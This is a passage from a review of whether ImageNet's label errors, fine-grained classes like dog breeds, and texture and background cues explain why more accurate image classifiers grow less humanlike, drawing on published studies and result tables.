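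Wrong labels can distort the highest scores only if networks can predict the errors. If the wrong labels were random picks from 1,000 classes, every network would match almost none of them, and the errors would lower all scores by the same proportion. But many of ImageNet's errors are systematic and also occur in the training set. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures, on the training images labelled "tiger cat", and it classified nearly a quarter of them as tigers. The validation set also has tigers labelled "tiger cat", so a network trained on such examples may call a tiger a "tiger cat" and be marked correct.

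Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 34 networks, using 1,428 images for which most workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet-Large, one of the most accurate networks, predicted the original wrong label for 19.6% of these images, while the smaller ResNet-18 did so for 6.5%. When the networks were scored on the corrected labels, ResNet-18 came first with 82.4%, and NASNet-Large fell to 29th with 66.3%.

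The reversal is less clear-cut than it looks from those two networks alone. AlexNet, an even weaker network than ResNet-18, came last on the corrected labels. Two copies of ResNet-50 from different software libraries scored 73.7% and 66.8%, so implementation alone can make a difference of about seven points. A ResNet-50 had also been used to select the images and propose the corrections, which may have favoured networks with similar predictions.

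The errors also have little effect on the overall ranking. These images are 2.9% of the validation set, so NASNet-Large's advantage in matching wrong labels adds less than 0.4 points to its ImageNet accuracy, while its lead over ResNet-18 is about 13 points. Northcutt and colleagues found that removing or correcting the errors left the ranking of the 34 networks essentially unchanged. Even ResNet-50 would fall behind ResNet-18 only if mislabelled images made up about 9% of the test set.

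### Whether corrected labels change the ranking

Newer models match more of the wrong labels, and more labels are now known to be wrong. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images in 625 ImageNet classes and scored several newer models on them. In about 9.5% of those images, the original label was wrong although another ImageNet class was present. The last column below, calculated from their published scores, is the number of images on which a model matched only the original label, divided by the number with a wrong label of this kind.

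| Model | Uses ImageNet's training labels? | Original labels | Corrected labels | Wrong labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Yes | 90.1% | 90.0% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | Yes | 88.2% | 88.9% | 58% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | Yes | 85.3% | 86.5% | 55% |
| DINOv3 | As examples for comparison | 84.2% | 85.6% | 54% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | No | 84.1% | 87.1% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | No | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38% |

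EfficientNetV2-XL and SigLIP 2, a model trained on pictures paired with text, are a real example of Models B and A. EfficientNetV2-XL leads by about one point with the original labels but trails by about half a point with the corrected ones. The two models score almost the same on images whose original label was correct, so EfficientNetV2-XL's lead came from the wrong labels.

The last column calls for some caution, because a model that matches a label the annotators rejected may distinguish dog breeds better than they do. It may also have learned which images ImageNet actually puts in a class, regardless of the class's name. But the gap between models trained with and without ImageNet's labels is what one would expect if the training and validation sets contain similar errors.

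The rankings change mainly between models trained in different ways. EVA-02, EfficientNet-L2 and EfficientNetV2-XL, which all learned from ImageNet's labels, keep their order. Volkov and colleagues found the same pattern on the full validation set, where the top two models stayed in place and two versions of SigLIP 2 overtook EfficientNetV2-XL. Almost all the networks in the studies of declining humanlikeness learned from ImageNet's labels, so such swaps would rarely affect them.

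Beyer and colleagues' list is a better guide to such networks, because nearly all its entries learned from ImageNet's labels. It gives ImageNet and ReaL accuracy for 29 networks and one combination of three. Sorting by ReaL accuracy instead swaps only two pairs of neighbours. For example, SimCLR leads ResNet-50 by half a point on ImageNet accuracy but is just below it on ReaL accuracy. Any rank correlation between accuracy and humanlikeness across these networks would therefore be almost the same with either score.

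The size of the gains does change. Each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with about 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the less accurate half of the networks, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Plotting humanlikeness against ReaL accuracy instead of ImageNet accuracy therefore squeezes the right-hand side of the graph, but it can't turn a falling line into a rising one. If anything, the line gets steeper, because the same loss of humanlikeness accompanies a smaller gain in accuracy.

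The squeezing does weaken comparisons among the very best networks. Noisy Student leads BiT-L, another top network of 2020, by 0.83 points with the original labels but by only 0.01 with ReaL. A trend that depends on the order of two such networks is weak evidence, and this is a further reason to be cautious about the frontier analyses by Linsley and colleagues.

People also find the answers of more accurate networks more reasonable. Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators whether each network's answer described something in the picture. Annotators accepted more answers from networks with higher ImageNet accuracy, and the increase was larger than the growing number of matches with ImageNet's labels could explain. They were also more likely to accept the mistakes of more accurate networks. For the best networks, they accepted the network's answer almost as often as ImageNet's label. Matching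 what people will accept is a weak form of humanlikeness, and these networks date from 2020 or earlier. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the highest-scoring networks were gaining accuracy mostly by copying errors in ImageNet's labels.

Replacing the validation set with one of its offshoots would not fix the label problem. Volkov and colleagues examined images on which GPT-5.4 (a later OpenAI model) and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. In the original validation set, that answer conflicted with the corrected labels 4.7% of the time. In ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected to imitate the original, it conflicted with the recorded labels 11.2% of the time. In ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that an earlier network got wrong, it did so 14.8% of the time, against 2.6% for the same classes in the original with corrected labels. If the two models are about as reliable on the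 new pictures as on the old ones, the extra conflicts come from bad labels. Choosing pictures that models fail on tends to select bad labels along with hard images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 32% of the checkable images in ImageNet-Hard, another test of this type, have no correct label.

### Where the decline begins

If wrong labels caused the decline, it should start near the top of the scale, where few real errors are left. Kumar and colleagues found that the perceptual similarity score peaks far lower, at 20–40% accuracy in most of their experiments. A network that improves from 40% to 66%, roughly the accuracy of their EfficientNet-B5, gains 26 points. If 12% of the labels are wrong, and the network goes from matching none of them to matching 61% (an assumption generous to the label explanation), they would account for about 7 of those points. At least 19 points would still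 come from correctly labelled pictures, so the network would have become much better at recognising objects while its perceptual similarity score fell.

The argument is weaker for monkey neurons and feature importance maps, where the turning points are at about 70% and 75%, but it still holds. One of Beyer and colleagues' networks scores 74.4% on the original ImageNet labels and 81.3% on the corrected ReaL labels, while another scores 85.4% and 89.1%. An 11-point gain on the original labels therefore corresponds to a gain of about 8 points on the corrected ones. Over almost the same range, from DenseNet-121 to ConvNeXt, agreement with the ClickMe maps fell steeply. Most of the accuracy gain over that range was real, so wrong and ambiguous labels can't explain the fall.

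Label errors could seriously mislead at higher accuracies, from the high 80s upwards, but models made real progress even there. Vasudevan and colleagues also reviewed the mistakes of Greedy Soups, a network with 90.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Out of the same 20,000 images, it was truly wrong on 249, compared with 378 for ViT-3B. Major errors fell from about 154 to 89. On a subset of 1,000 images that people had also classified, both networks scored higher overall (97.8% and 98.6%) than the best human (97.4%), although the human was still slightly ahead on objects other than animals and plants, with 99.0%.

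### Wrong labels in the training set

Correcting the validation labels changes a network's score but not the network itself, whereas training on corrected labels produces a different network. The training set came from the same search-and-confirm process, so it probably has similar faults, but Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set and make no claim about the rest.

Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 ImageNet validation images also appear in the training set, every one under a different label. When they removed the copies from the training set and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy on those 797 images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy remained at 76.0%. The original network had evidently memorised some of the conflicting labels, but this had hardly affected its accuracy on other images.

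Beyer and colleagues used the network BiT-L to clean ImageNet's training set. For each tenth of the images, they trained BiT-L on the other nine tenths and used it to label that tenth. They deleted every image whose original label differed from BiT-L's, about 10% of the total. They also tried a different loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so that a network can label both a desk and the computer on it.

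The benefit was greatest in long training. The ReaL accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 82.5% after 90 passes through the images to 81.6% after 900. With the cleaned labels and the new loss, it reached 84.1% after 900. The larger ResNet-152 fell from 84.1% to 82.3% with standard training, but reached 84.5% with both changes. Noisy labels had been making the networks worse at recognition, at least in long training runs.

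Beyer and colleagues did not measure whether the networks trained on cleaned labels were also more humanlike. Their networks would suit that test well, because they share a design and most of their training pictures and differ mainly in the labels. If noisy training labels cause the decline in humanlikeness, the networks trained on cleaned labels should agree more with people, and their advantage should grow with longer training.

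Wrong and ambiguous labels are unlikely to explain the decline in perceptual similarity, because it begins long before they start to harm recognition. In Kumar and colleagues' study, some ResNets scored highest on perceptual similarity after fewer than five passes through the training images. In Beyer and colleagues' experiment, a standard ResNet-50 was still getting better at recognition between 90 and 270 passes and got worse only after that. The two studies used different image sizes and training settings, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

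Training labels are a more plausible cause of the decline in the humanlikeness of feature importance maps. To answer "pickelhaube" for a picture dominated by a uniform, a network has to give weight to things that people consider secondary. About a third of the validation images contain more than one class, and more capable networks may be better at learning which object is labeled. Noisy labels can encourage this strategy but don't make it necessary, since the harmonized networks of Fel and colleagues avoided it with the same labels.

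## Do dog breeds and other fine-grained classes push models away from human categories?

Even with perfect labels, ImageNet's classes would differ from the categories most people use. This seems to make networks less humanlike, since networks trained on broader categories judge which objects are similar more as people do. But this effect is already present at ordinary levels of accuracy, and dog breeds account for only about an eighth of the accuracy networks have gained since ResNet-50. Fine-grained classes therefore seem to make networks less humanlike in general, but do little to explain why humanlikeness falls as accuracy rises.

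### What the classes are

*Bugs in the Data* counts 398 animal classes among ImageNet's 1,000. Of these, 269 are wild animals, 127 are breeds of domestic animals (nearly all dogs), and two are extinct animals (the trilobite and the triceratops). Including plants and fungi, about 410 classes are organisms. The other 590 or so are objects and a few kinds of scene, such as "lakeshore".

ImageNet divides some animals much more finely than others, with about 120 classes for dogs and one for ants. About half of all its wild-animal classes cover a single species, but only one of its 27 insect classes does, the monarch butterfly.

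ImageNet has narrow classes for objects as well as animals. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 1,000 classes and grouped those that an untrained person could reasonably confuse, such as the cornet and the French horn. They formed 161 groups, the largest containing 31 classes. Only 74 classes could not reasonably be confused with any other class.

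### Basic-level categories

Most people who see a Norwich terrier call it a dog. Psychologists call "dog" a basic-level category, "Norwich terrier" a subordinate one and "mammal" a superordinate one. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found in 1976 that adults identify objects faster and more accurately at the basic level than at the other two (described in Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021, *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*). Children also learn basic-level names early, although some studies suggest that infants grasp broader categories first.

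Overall shape is usually enough to tell a dog from a car. Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which are separate ImageNet classes, differ mainly in whether their ears stand up or fold over. A network that has to separate them needs features that most people never use. Peychev and colleagues speculate that texture is particularly helpful for such distinctions between organisms.

Standard training also does not reward a network for grouping dogs together. The loss depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct class, so mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier can produce the same loss as mistaking it for a container ship. In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) plotted the internal representations of a network trained on the 1,000 classes and found dogs scattered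 over several clusters. When they trained the same design on basic-level labels, the breeds formed one tight cluster.

Still, learning to tell breeds apart need not make anyone worse at recognizing dogs. A dog-show judge can distinguish the two terriers and knows that both are dogs. Fine-grained classes can make a network less humanlike only if the features it learns for breeds displace or outweigh the features that people use.

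### How well people do on ImageNet

The often-quoted 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, with five guesses for each. A second person, who practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12.0%. Russakovsky and colleagues report that many images took seconds to label, but some dog breeds, birds and monkeys took several minutes of concentrated effort.

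Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a much more careful test, with five of the researchers as labellers. The labellers practised on validation images kept out of the test, with special exercises on dogs, terriers, monkeys, insects, rays, and marmots and beavers, and got immediate feedback on each answer. They also wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. Each then labelled 2,000 images over four weeks, half from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNet-V2, with the guide and 100 example photographs of every class at hand. The typical image took 26 seconds, but some took as long as 40 minutes. The researchers accepted any correct label, not just ImageNet's.

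The table gives results for the ImageNet half. The dog figures are calculated from the published accuracies with and without the 118 classes that Shankar and colleagues count as dogs. They are approximate because they rest on only about 118 photographs.

| | All classes | Objects | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people (lowest to highest) | 91.9–97.2% | 97.0–99.1% | 75–86% |
| FixResNeXt, the best network tested | 95.5% | 95.0% | 92% |
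| AdvProp | 93.6% | 92.3% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 82.5% | 79% |

All five people were more accurate than every network on objects, and FixResNeXt was more accurate than all five on dogs. All five people misclassified the same ten test images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks in the study misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects. Only two images, both of dogs, were misclassified by every person and every network. So different parts of ImageNet are hard for people and for networks, even after the people have studied for it. When Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the best human with updated labels, that person still did worse on organisms (95.4%) than on objects (99.0%).

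People without this training would do far worse on the breeds. Someone who recognised everything else perfectly but guessed among the breeds would lose nearly all of the 12 points that dogs contribute to the score. So a network above a certain accuracy must be doing something that ordinary people can't. But this is a difference in knowledge, which need not show up on a test of humanlikeness. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, measured error consistency with 16 broad categories, so nobody had to name a breed.

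### Wild animals with the wrong names

The wildlife classes also have faulty labels, which makes their fine distinctions less meaningful. *Bugs in the Data* reports that twenty specialists checked all 13,450 validation images of wild animals and found 12.3% mislabelled. This is close to the error rate that Volkov and colleagues found for the whole validation set, so wild animals are labelled about as accurately as the rest on average. But the error rate is 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half of the images are mislabelled.

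Some labelling errors turn a narrow class into a broader one. The black-footed ferret is an endangered American species, but only two of the 50 photographs with that label show one, and almost all the others show pet ferrets indoors. A network that learned to label any ferret a black-footed ferret would score well on this class, and it would be grouping ferrets much as a layperson does.

Other labelling errors reward a network for drawing distinctions that don't exist in nature. In the "crane" class, 22% of the images show herons and egrets, and many of the egrets belong to a species that has its own ImageNet class. To match the labels on both classes, a network would have to learn which egrets are labelled as cranes, perhaps from the background or the style of the photograph. Such cases can have only a limited effect on the overall score, because all mislabelled wildlife images make up 3.3%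 of the validation set.

### Training on broader categories

The most direct way to test whether narrow classes make networks less humanlike is to keep the pictures and change the labels. Mehta and Bonner (2026) ran the largest such test in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They trained networks on about a million ImageNet pictures, sorted into either the usual 1,000 classes or between 2 and 64 broad ones. To make the broad classes, they took the internal representations of an already trained network, found the directions along which the pictures varied most, and split the pictures at the median of each direction, so that three directions give eight classes.

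They compared the networks with brains and behaviour using representational similarity analysis. This method measures how differently a system responds to the two images in each pair, then correlates the network's differences with the brain's or with people's judgments. Unlike neural predictivity, it fits no weights, so features that dominate the network's representation also dominate the network's score.

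Networks trained on as few as eight broad classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class networks in similarity to human brain scans and to recordings from monkey inferotemporal cortex. They were clearly better at matching human similarity judgments, which were derived from 4.7 million choices in an odd-one-out task. The pattern held for an AlexNet-style network, a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. AlexNet-style networks trained on broad classes with only 10,000 pictures still matched the human judgments better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full million.

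Mehta and Bonner derived their most successful classes from CLIP, so the labels may have been less simple than they seemed, passing on to the new networks some of what CLIP had learned from captions. To address this, they also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The network trained on these classes did slightly less well than the one trained on the CLIP classes, but it still equalled the 1,000-class network on human brain scans and beat it on similarity judgments. Narrow labels therefore seem to make a network's similarity judgments less humanlike, with much less effect on its match to the brain.

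Dogs can't be the whole reason. The eight-class network agreed better with people on 82% of 1,854 kinds of object, and its average agreement was higher in all ten groups that Mehta and Bonner examined, including clothing and body parts. The improvement was largest for living things, as one would expect if the many animal classes were especially harmful.

Peterson and colleagues had found a similar effect with basic-level labels. They compared an InceptionV3 network trained on the usual 1,000 classes with one trained on 308 basic-level classes covering the same pictures. The 1,000-class network explained 38% of the variation in people's ratings of how similar 120 images were, and the basic-level network explained 57%. But they downloaded the 1,000-class network pretrained and trained the other themselves, so the training may have differed in more than the labels. In earlier work, a different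 network trained on the 1,000 classes had also scored about as well as their basic-level network.

The last labels a network learned from seemed to matter most. A network trained on basic-level labels and then adjusted using the narrow ones as well explained only 41%, while one trained in the reverse order explained 57%. Linsley and colleagues' main networks finished with a round of ImageNet training, which may therefore have undone some of their gains from broader data.

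Ahn and colleagues compared basic-level labels with even broader ones. They grouped 30 ImageNet categories, such as "banana" and "van", into 10 superordinate categories, such as "fruit" and "vehicle". They trained copies of one small network on only the basic labels, only the superordinate labels, or both in either order. Then 51 people made 9,697 choices about which of three objects was the odd one out. When all three objects came from different superordinate categories, the network trained only on superordinate labels predicted 63% of choices, and the one trained only on basic labels predicted 59%. When two of the three shared a superordinate category, the networks that had learned superordinate labels predicted about 90%, compared with 87% for the one trained only on basic labels.

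The order was different when the models were ranked by how well they matched brain scans. Training on superordinate labels first and basic ones second gave the best match (an average correlation of 0.54), basic labels alone gave 0.50, and superordinate labels alone gave the worst, 0.42. Only the difference between the best and the worst was statistically significant. The scans came from three people who had seen two pictures per category, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

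It is also unclear whether the meaning of the broad labels mattered. Ahn and colleagues trained a network first on scrambled superordinate categories, such as one containing flutes, lemons and lions, and then on the basic labels. It sometimes matched the brain about as well as a network that started with sensible categories. But Mehta and Bonner found that training on broad classes based on raw pixels, such as dark and light pictures, made a network less like the brain than an untrained one. The results may differ because Ahn and colleagues trained on basic labels after the scrambled ones. They never trained a network on breeds, so their experiment provides little evidence about fine-grained classes.

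### Ecoset

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, replaced the pictures as well as the labels. Their dataset, ecoset, which Gokce and Schrimpf later used, takes its categories from the concrete nouns that occur most often in film and television subtitles. They kept only nouns that name basic-level categories, including "man", "woman" and "child", and a single class for dogs. They trained AlexNet and vNet, a ten-layer network modelled on the human visual system, ten times each on ecoset and ten times each on ImageNet.

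In the final layers, networks trained on ecoset explained more of the explainable variation in human brain scans. The gain was up to 13 percentage points for AlexNet and 17 for vNet with pictures of natural scenes, and up to 12 and 9 points with isolated objects. Agreement with people who had arranged pictures by similarity on a screen rose by 6.8 points for AlexNet and 5.7 for vNet. Mehrer and colleagues call the benefits modest.

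They ruled out two other explanations by cutting both datasets to 565 classes with equal numbers of pictures, and the advantage remained. Any of several remaining differences could still have helped. Only 12.7% of ecoset's pictures also appear in ImageNet's classification set. Ecoset also has classes for people, and its creators checked it until they expected fewer than 4% of the labels in any category to be wrong.

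The best evidence that the categories themselves mattered is that training on ecoset improved networks' representations of people and animals more than their representations of objects, even though only 19% of ecoset's classes are animate, compared with 39% of ImageNet's. ImageNet's larger share of animal classes evidently had not helped networks represent animals as people do. But the benefit doesn't extend to every test. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* tested whether training on ecoset gives AlexNet a human-like bias towards seeing animal-shaped objects as animals, and found its representations very similar to those of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

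### Whether fine-grained classes explain the decline

These experiments compare networks trained on different labels, whereas the decline appears among networks trained on the same labels that reach different accuracies. If narrow classes made every ImageNet network less humanlike by the same amount, all the scores would be lower, but they wouldn't fall as accuracy rises. Narrow classes could produce a decline only if they had a larger effect on more accurate networks. The experiments also don't include feature importance maps or the perceptual similarity score, the two measures on which the decline is clearest.

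Shankar and colleagues' results suggest that the most accurate networks don't owe their lead to fine distinctions, which could have made the effect grow. ResNet-50 scores about 76% on the original labels, close to the point where feature importance maps start to become less humanlike. From ResNet-50 to FixResNeXt, accuracy rose by 11.3 points when any correct label counted as right. Dogs contributed about 1.5 of those points, or 13%, which is about their share of the classes. Objects contributed about 7.4 points and other organisms the remaining 2.4. Even if ResNet-50 named every dog correctly, it would gain only about 2.5 points.

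Objects can have fine-grained classes too, so results on dogs alone can't answer the question. Peychev and colleagues automatically sorted the errors of 962 networks. After setting aside answers that were actually correct, they identified confusions within their 161 groups, near misses for things that have no ImageNet class, unusual examples, and errors that a related object in the picture could explain. They called the remaining errors severe failures. Confusions within a group made up as much as 88% of a network's errors on organisms and 50% on objects.

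As networks became more accurate, severe failures made up a shrinking share of their errors. For objects, this share fell about three times as fast above 80% ImageNet accuracy as below it. Suppose a network's errors fall from 200 to 100 while the severe share drops from 40% to 20%. Its severe failures then fall from 80 to 20, and its other errors only from 120 to 80. Networks above 80% accuracy were thus reducing severe failures proportionally more than other errors, which is the opposite of what would have to be true if fine-grained classes explained the decline in humanlikeness.

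Fine-grained classes could affect humanlikeness more in networks that improve on ViT-3B than they did between 70% and 90% accuracy. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel counted 378 real errors by ViT-3B, of which 242 were confusions between similar classes. A network that improves much on ViT-3B will have to get better at telling such classes apart.

A more decisive test would be to remove the fine-grained classes and see whether the decline disappears. None of the five main studies of the decline reports doing this. Researchers could do it without training new networks. They could take the public networks that Linsley and colleagues used and score them only on the 590 object classes, or use Peychev and colleagues' groups and count any answer in the right group as correct. They could then plot humanlikeness against the new score. Judging by the three networks in the table above, little would probably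 change. Without dogs, the networks score 84.9%, 94.1% and 96.0%, in the same order and almost the same distance apart as with dogs included. For feature importance maps, the researchers would also have to leave out pictures of dogs when comparing networks with people.

Rescoring can't show how narrow labels affect a network during training. To find out, researchers would have to train one design at several sizes on the same pictures, once with the 1,000 labels and once with merged labels, and track humanlikeness as accuracy rises. If only the networks trained with 1,000 labels became less humanlike, fine-grained training would be the likely cause. Mehta and Bonner have networks of four designs trained on both kinds of label, but they compared them after 20 passes through the pictures and did not vary the size of each design. They plan to release these networks, so others could at least check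 whether broad labels also make feature importance maps more humanlike.

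## Do backgrounds, textures and other cues in ImageNet reward nonhuman strategies?

ImageNet's photographs could make networks less humanlike regardless of the labels. Networks trained on them rely on textures, backgrounds and scattered pixels in ways that people don't. But less accurate networks do this too, so these cues can explain a decline in humanlikeness only if more accurate networks rely on them more. On most measurements, more accurate networks rely on them less or about the same amount. Part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and humanlike vision comes from how engineers crop and alter the training images.

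### How a network comes to use a shortcut

The usual loss for one image is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. This loss doesn't depend on what evidence the network used. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that a network can therefore improve by using any correlation between images and labels that carries over to new images.

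Suppose a picture shows either a swan or a goose on a lake, and the bird's outline makes "swan" four times as likely as "goose". A network that uses only the outline gives "swan" a probability of 0.80, for a loss of 0.22 if the bird is a swan. If lakes are three times as common behind ImageNet's swans as behind its geese, a network that also uses the lake gives "swan" a probability of 0.92 (odds of 12 to 1), which cuts the loss to 0.08. Training will therefore push the network towards using the lake. Its ImageNet accuracy will probably rise too, because the validation pictures came from the same searches as the training pictures.

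A better network might rely on the lake less. If it can tell the birds apart from the outline with odds of 99 to 1, its loss is already 0.01, and using the lake can barely lower it. But a larger network may detect faint cues that a smaller one misses. We have to measure which effect is stronger.

### Textures

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested what people and networks do when shape and texture disagree. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. In this cue-conflict test, shape bias is

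shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. ResNet-50 can evidently learn to use shape, but ordinary ImageNet doesn't require it to. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested the same patch-based design on the repainted pictures, that figure was only 10%.

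However, the cue-conflict test is seriously flawed because style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the picture than shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture around the object raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on stylized pictures did.

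Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead removed one cue at a time and compared twenty people with twelve networks. When they smoothed away texture but kept the edges, a ResNet-50 with basic training retained 80% of its original accuracy and people retained 98% of theirs. When they cut each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, the ResNet-50 retained only 28% and people 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning small contours and parts, and not on texture.

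The same ResNet-50 design with a modern training recipe retained 62% after shuffling, and several newer designs came even closer to people. The gap with people therefore shrank in these models, though EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 did even worse than the basic ResNet-50. Modern recipes also alter training images in ways that resemble patch shuffling, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar images.

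### Backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Their test set, ImageNet-9, has nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. In one version, each object's new background comes from another picture of the same class, and in a second it comes from a picture of a random class. The background gap is the accuracy a network loses between the first version and the second, when the background stops matching the object. Both versions have the rough edges left by cutting and pasting, so the comparison controls for them. A third version shows only the background, and guessing would score 11%.

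The table gives the results for the five networks that had learned from the whole of ImageNet.

| ImageNet accuracy | Matching background | Random background | Background gap (points) | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 15.7% |
| 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 11.9% |
| 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| 78.5% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 20.7% |
| 80.0% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 20.6% |

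The more accurate networks were better at guessing the class from the background alone, yet they lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. These findings are compatible because a network can learn more about which birds appear on lakes and still recognise a swan well enough to name it correctly in a desert.

Xiao and colleagues infer, without having tested people, that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures by itself. People use context too, especially when an object is blurred or partly hidden. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that a drop in accuracy is also an imperfect sign of reliance on backgrounds, since a network can attend to the right object and still confuse a jaguar with a cheetah.

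Training on narrow classes seems to reduce networks' reliance on backgrounds slightly. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures with either 144 narrow labels or nine broad ones, and the background gap was 2.3 points smaller with the narrow labels. Backgrounds are little use for telling two breeds of dog apart, so a network has to use features of the dog itself. Broad labels may therefore make a network's use of backgrounds slightly less humanlike, even though they may make its similarity judgments more humanlike.

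### Small sets of pixels

Some of the cues that networks use have no obvious meaning. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took photographs that the network Inception v3 classified confidently and masked the least important pixels, step by step, for as long as it remained at least 90% confident. On average, 9% of the picture was enough to maintain that confidence. The remaining pixels were often near the image's borders, away from the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they showed sky. Carter and colleagues call confident decisions based on such meaningless regions overinterpretation.

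To check whether these pixels show only that networks are overconfident, the team reduced every ImageNet picture to a tenth of its pixels and trained new networks on what was left. The new networks reached 71.4% accuracy on validation pictures reduced in the same way, compared with about 77% for the original network on whole pictures, so the pixels do predict the labels. But the original network had selected them after processing the whole picture, so their positions may have given the new networks some information about its prediction.

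Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10, a separate dataset of very small pictures in ten categories. Four people who saw 5% of each picture's pixels named the right category 19% of the time, while networks were right on more than 90% of such pictures.

The study doesn't show whether overinterpretation grows with accuracy. Carter and colleagues chose not to compare different networks, because 90% confidence may mean different things in each. But they found that averaging the predictions of several CIFAR-10 networks raised accuracy and reduced overinterpretation, in that more pixels were needed for a confident answer.

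### Whether reliance grows with accuracy

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) made the largest set of measurements, testing 326 public networks in *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* They measured shape bias with the cue-conflict images, and object focus with a test like that of Xiao and colleagues. An object focus of 1 means that changing the background does not reduce a network's accuracy. Both scores were positively correlated with ImageNet accuracy. Because these correlations cover the whole range of accuracy, the scores could still fall among the most accurate networks, so the values for individual networks are more informative.

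| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias | Object focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 22% | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81% | 40% | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16 with MAE pretraining | 84% | 36% | 0.95 |
| SwinV2-B | 86% | 41% | 0.96 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87% | 40% | 0.96 |
| EVA-02-B | 88% | 34% | 0.97 |

These networks became less dependent on backgrounds over the range where feature importance maps become less humanlike. Their shape bias rose at first, then levelled off at around 40%, far below the human figure. The table may make the best networks look too good, because Hesse and colleagues singled out three of them for high scores on a combined ranking that includes shape bias and object focus. Even so, it shows little sign of growing reliance on textures or backgrounds.

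A few worked examples in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) also suggest that more accurate networks depend less on such cues. In five cases, corrupting a region that contained a misleading cue lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 48 to 74 points. The same corruption lowered the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a more accurate network, by 11 to 45 points.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compared 16 designs trained with the same settings and found that shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues' original four networks seem to suggest the opposite, since AlexNet was the least accurate and had the highest shape bias, but those networks differed in too many ways to establish a trend.

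### Augmentation as a rival cause

Hermann and colleagues also found the opposite trend when they kept the design fixed and varied the augmentation. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a picture. A small crop often cuts off an object's outline but leaves its texture intact. When they trained ResNet-50 on the centre of each picture instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Three other designs changed in the same direction.

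They then added other alterations to ResNet-50's training, one after another:

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| No crops smaller than 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% |
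| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

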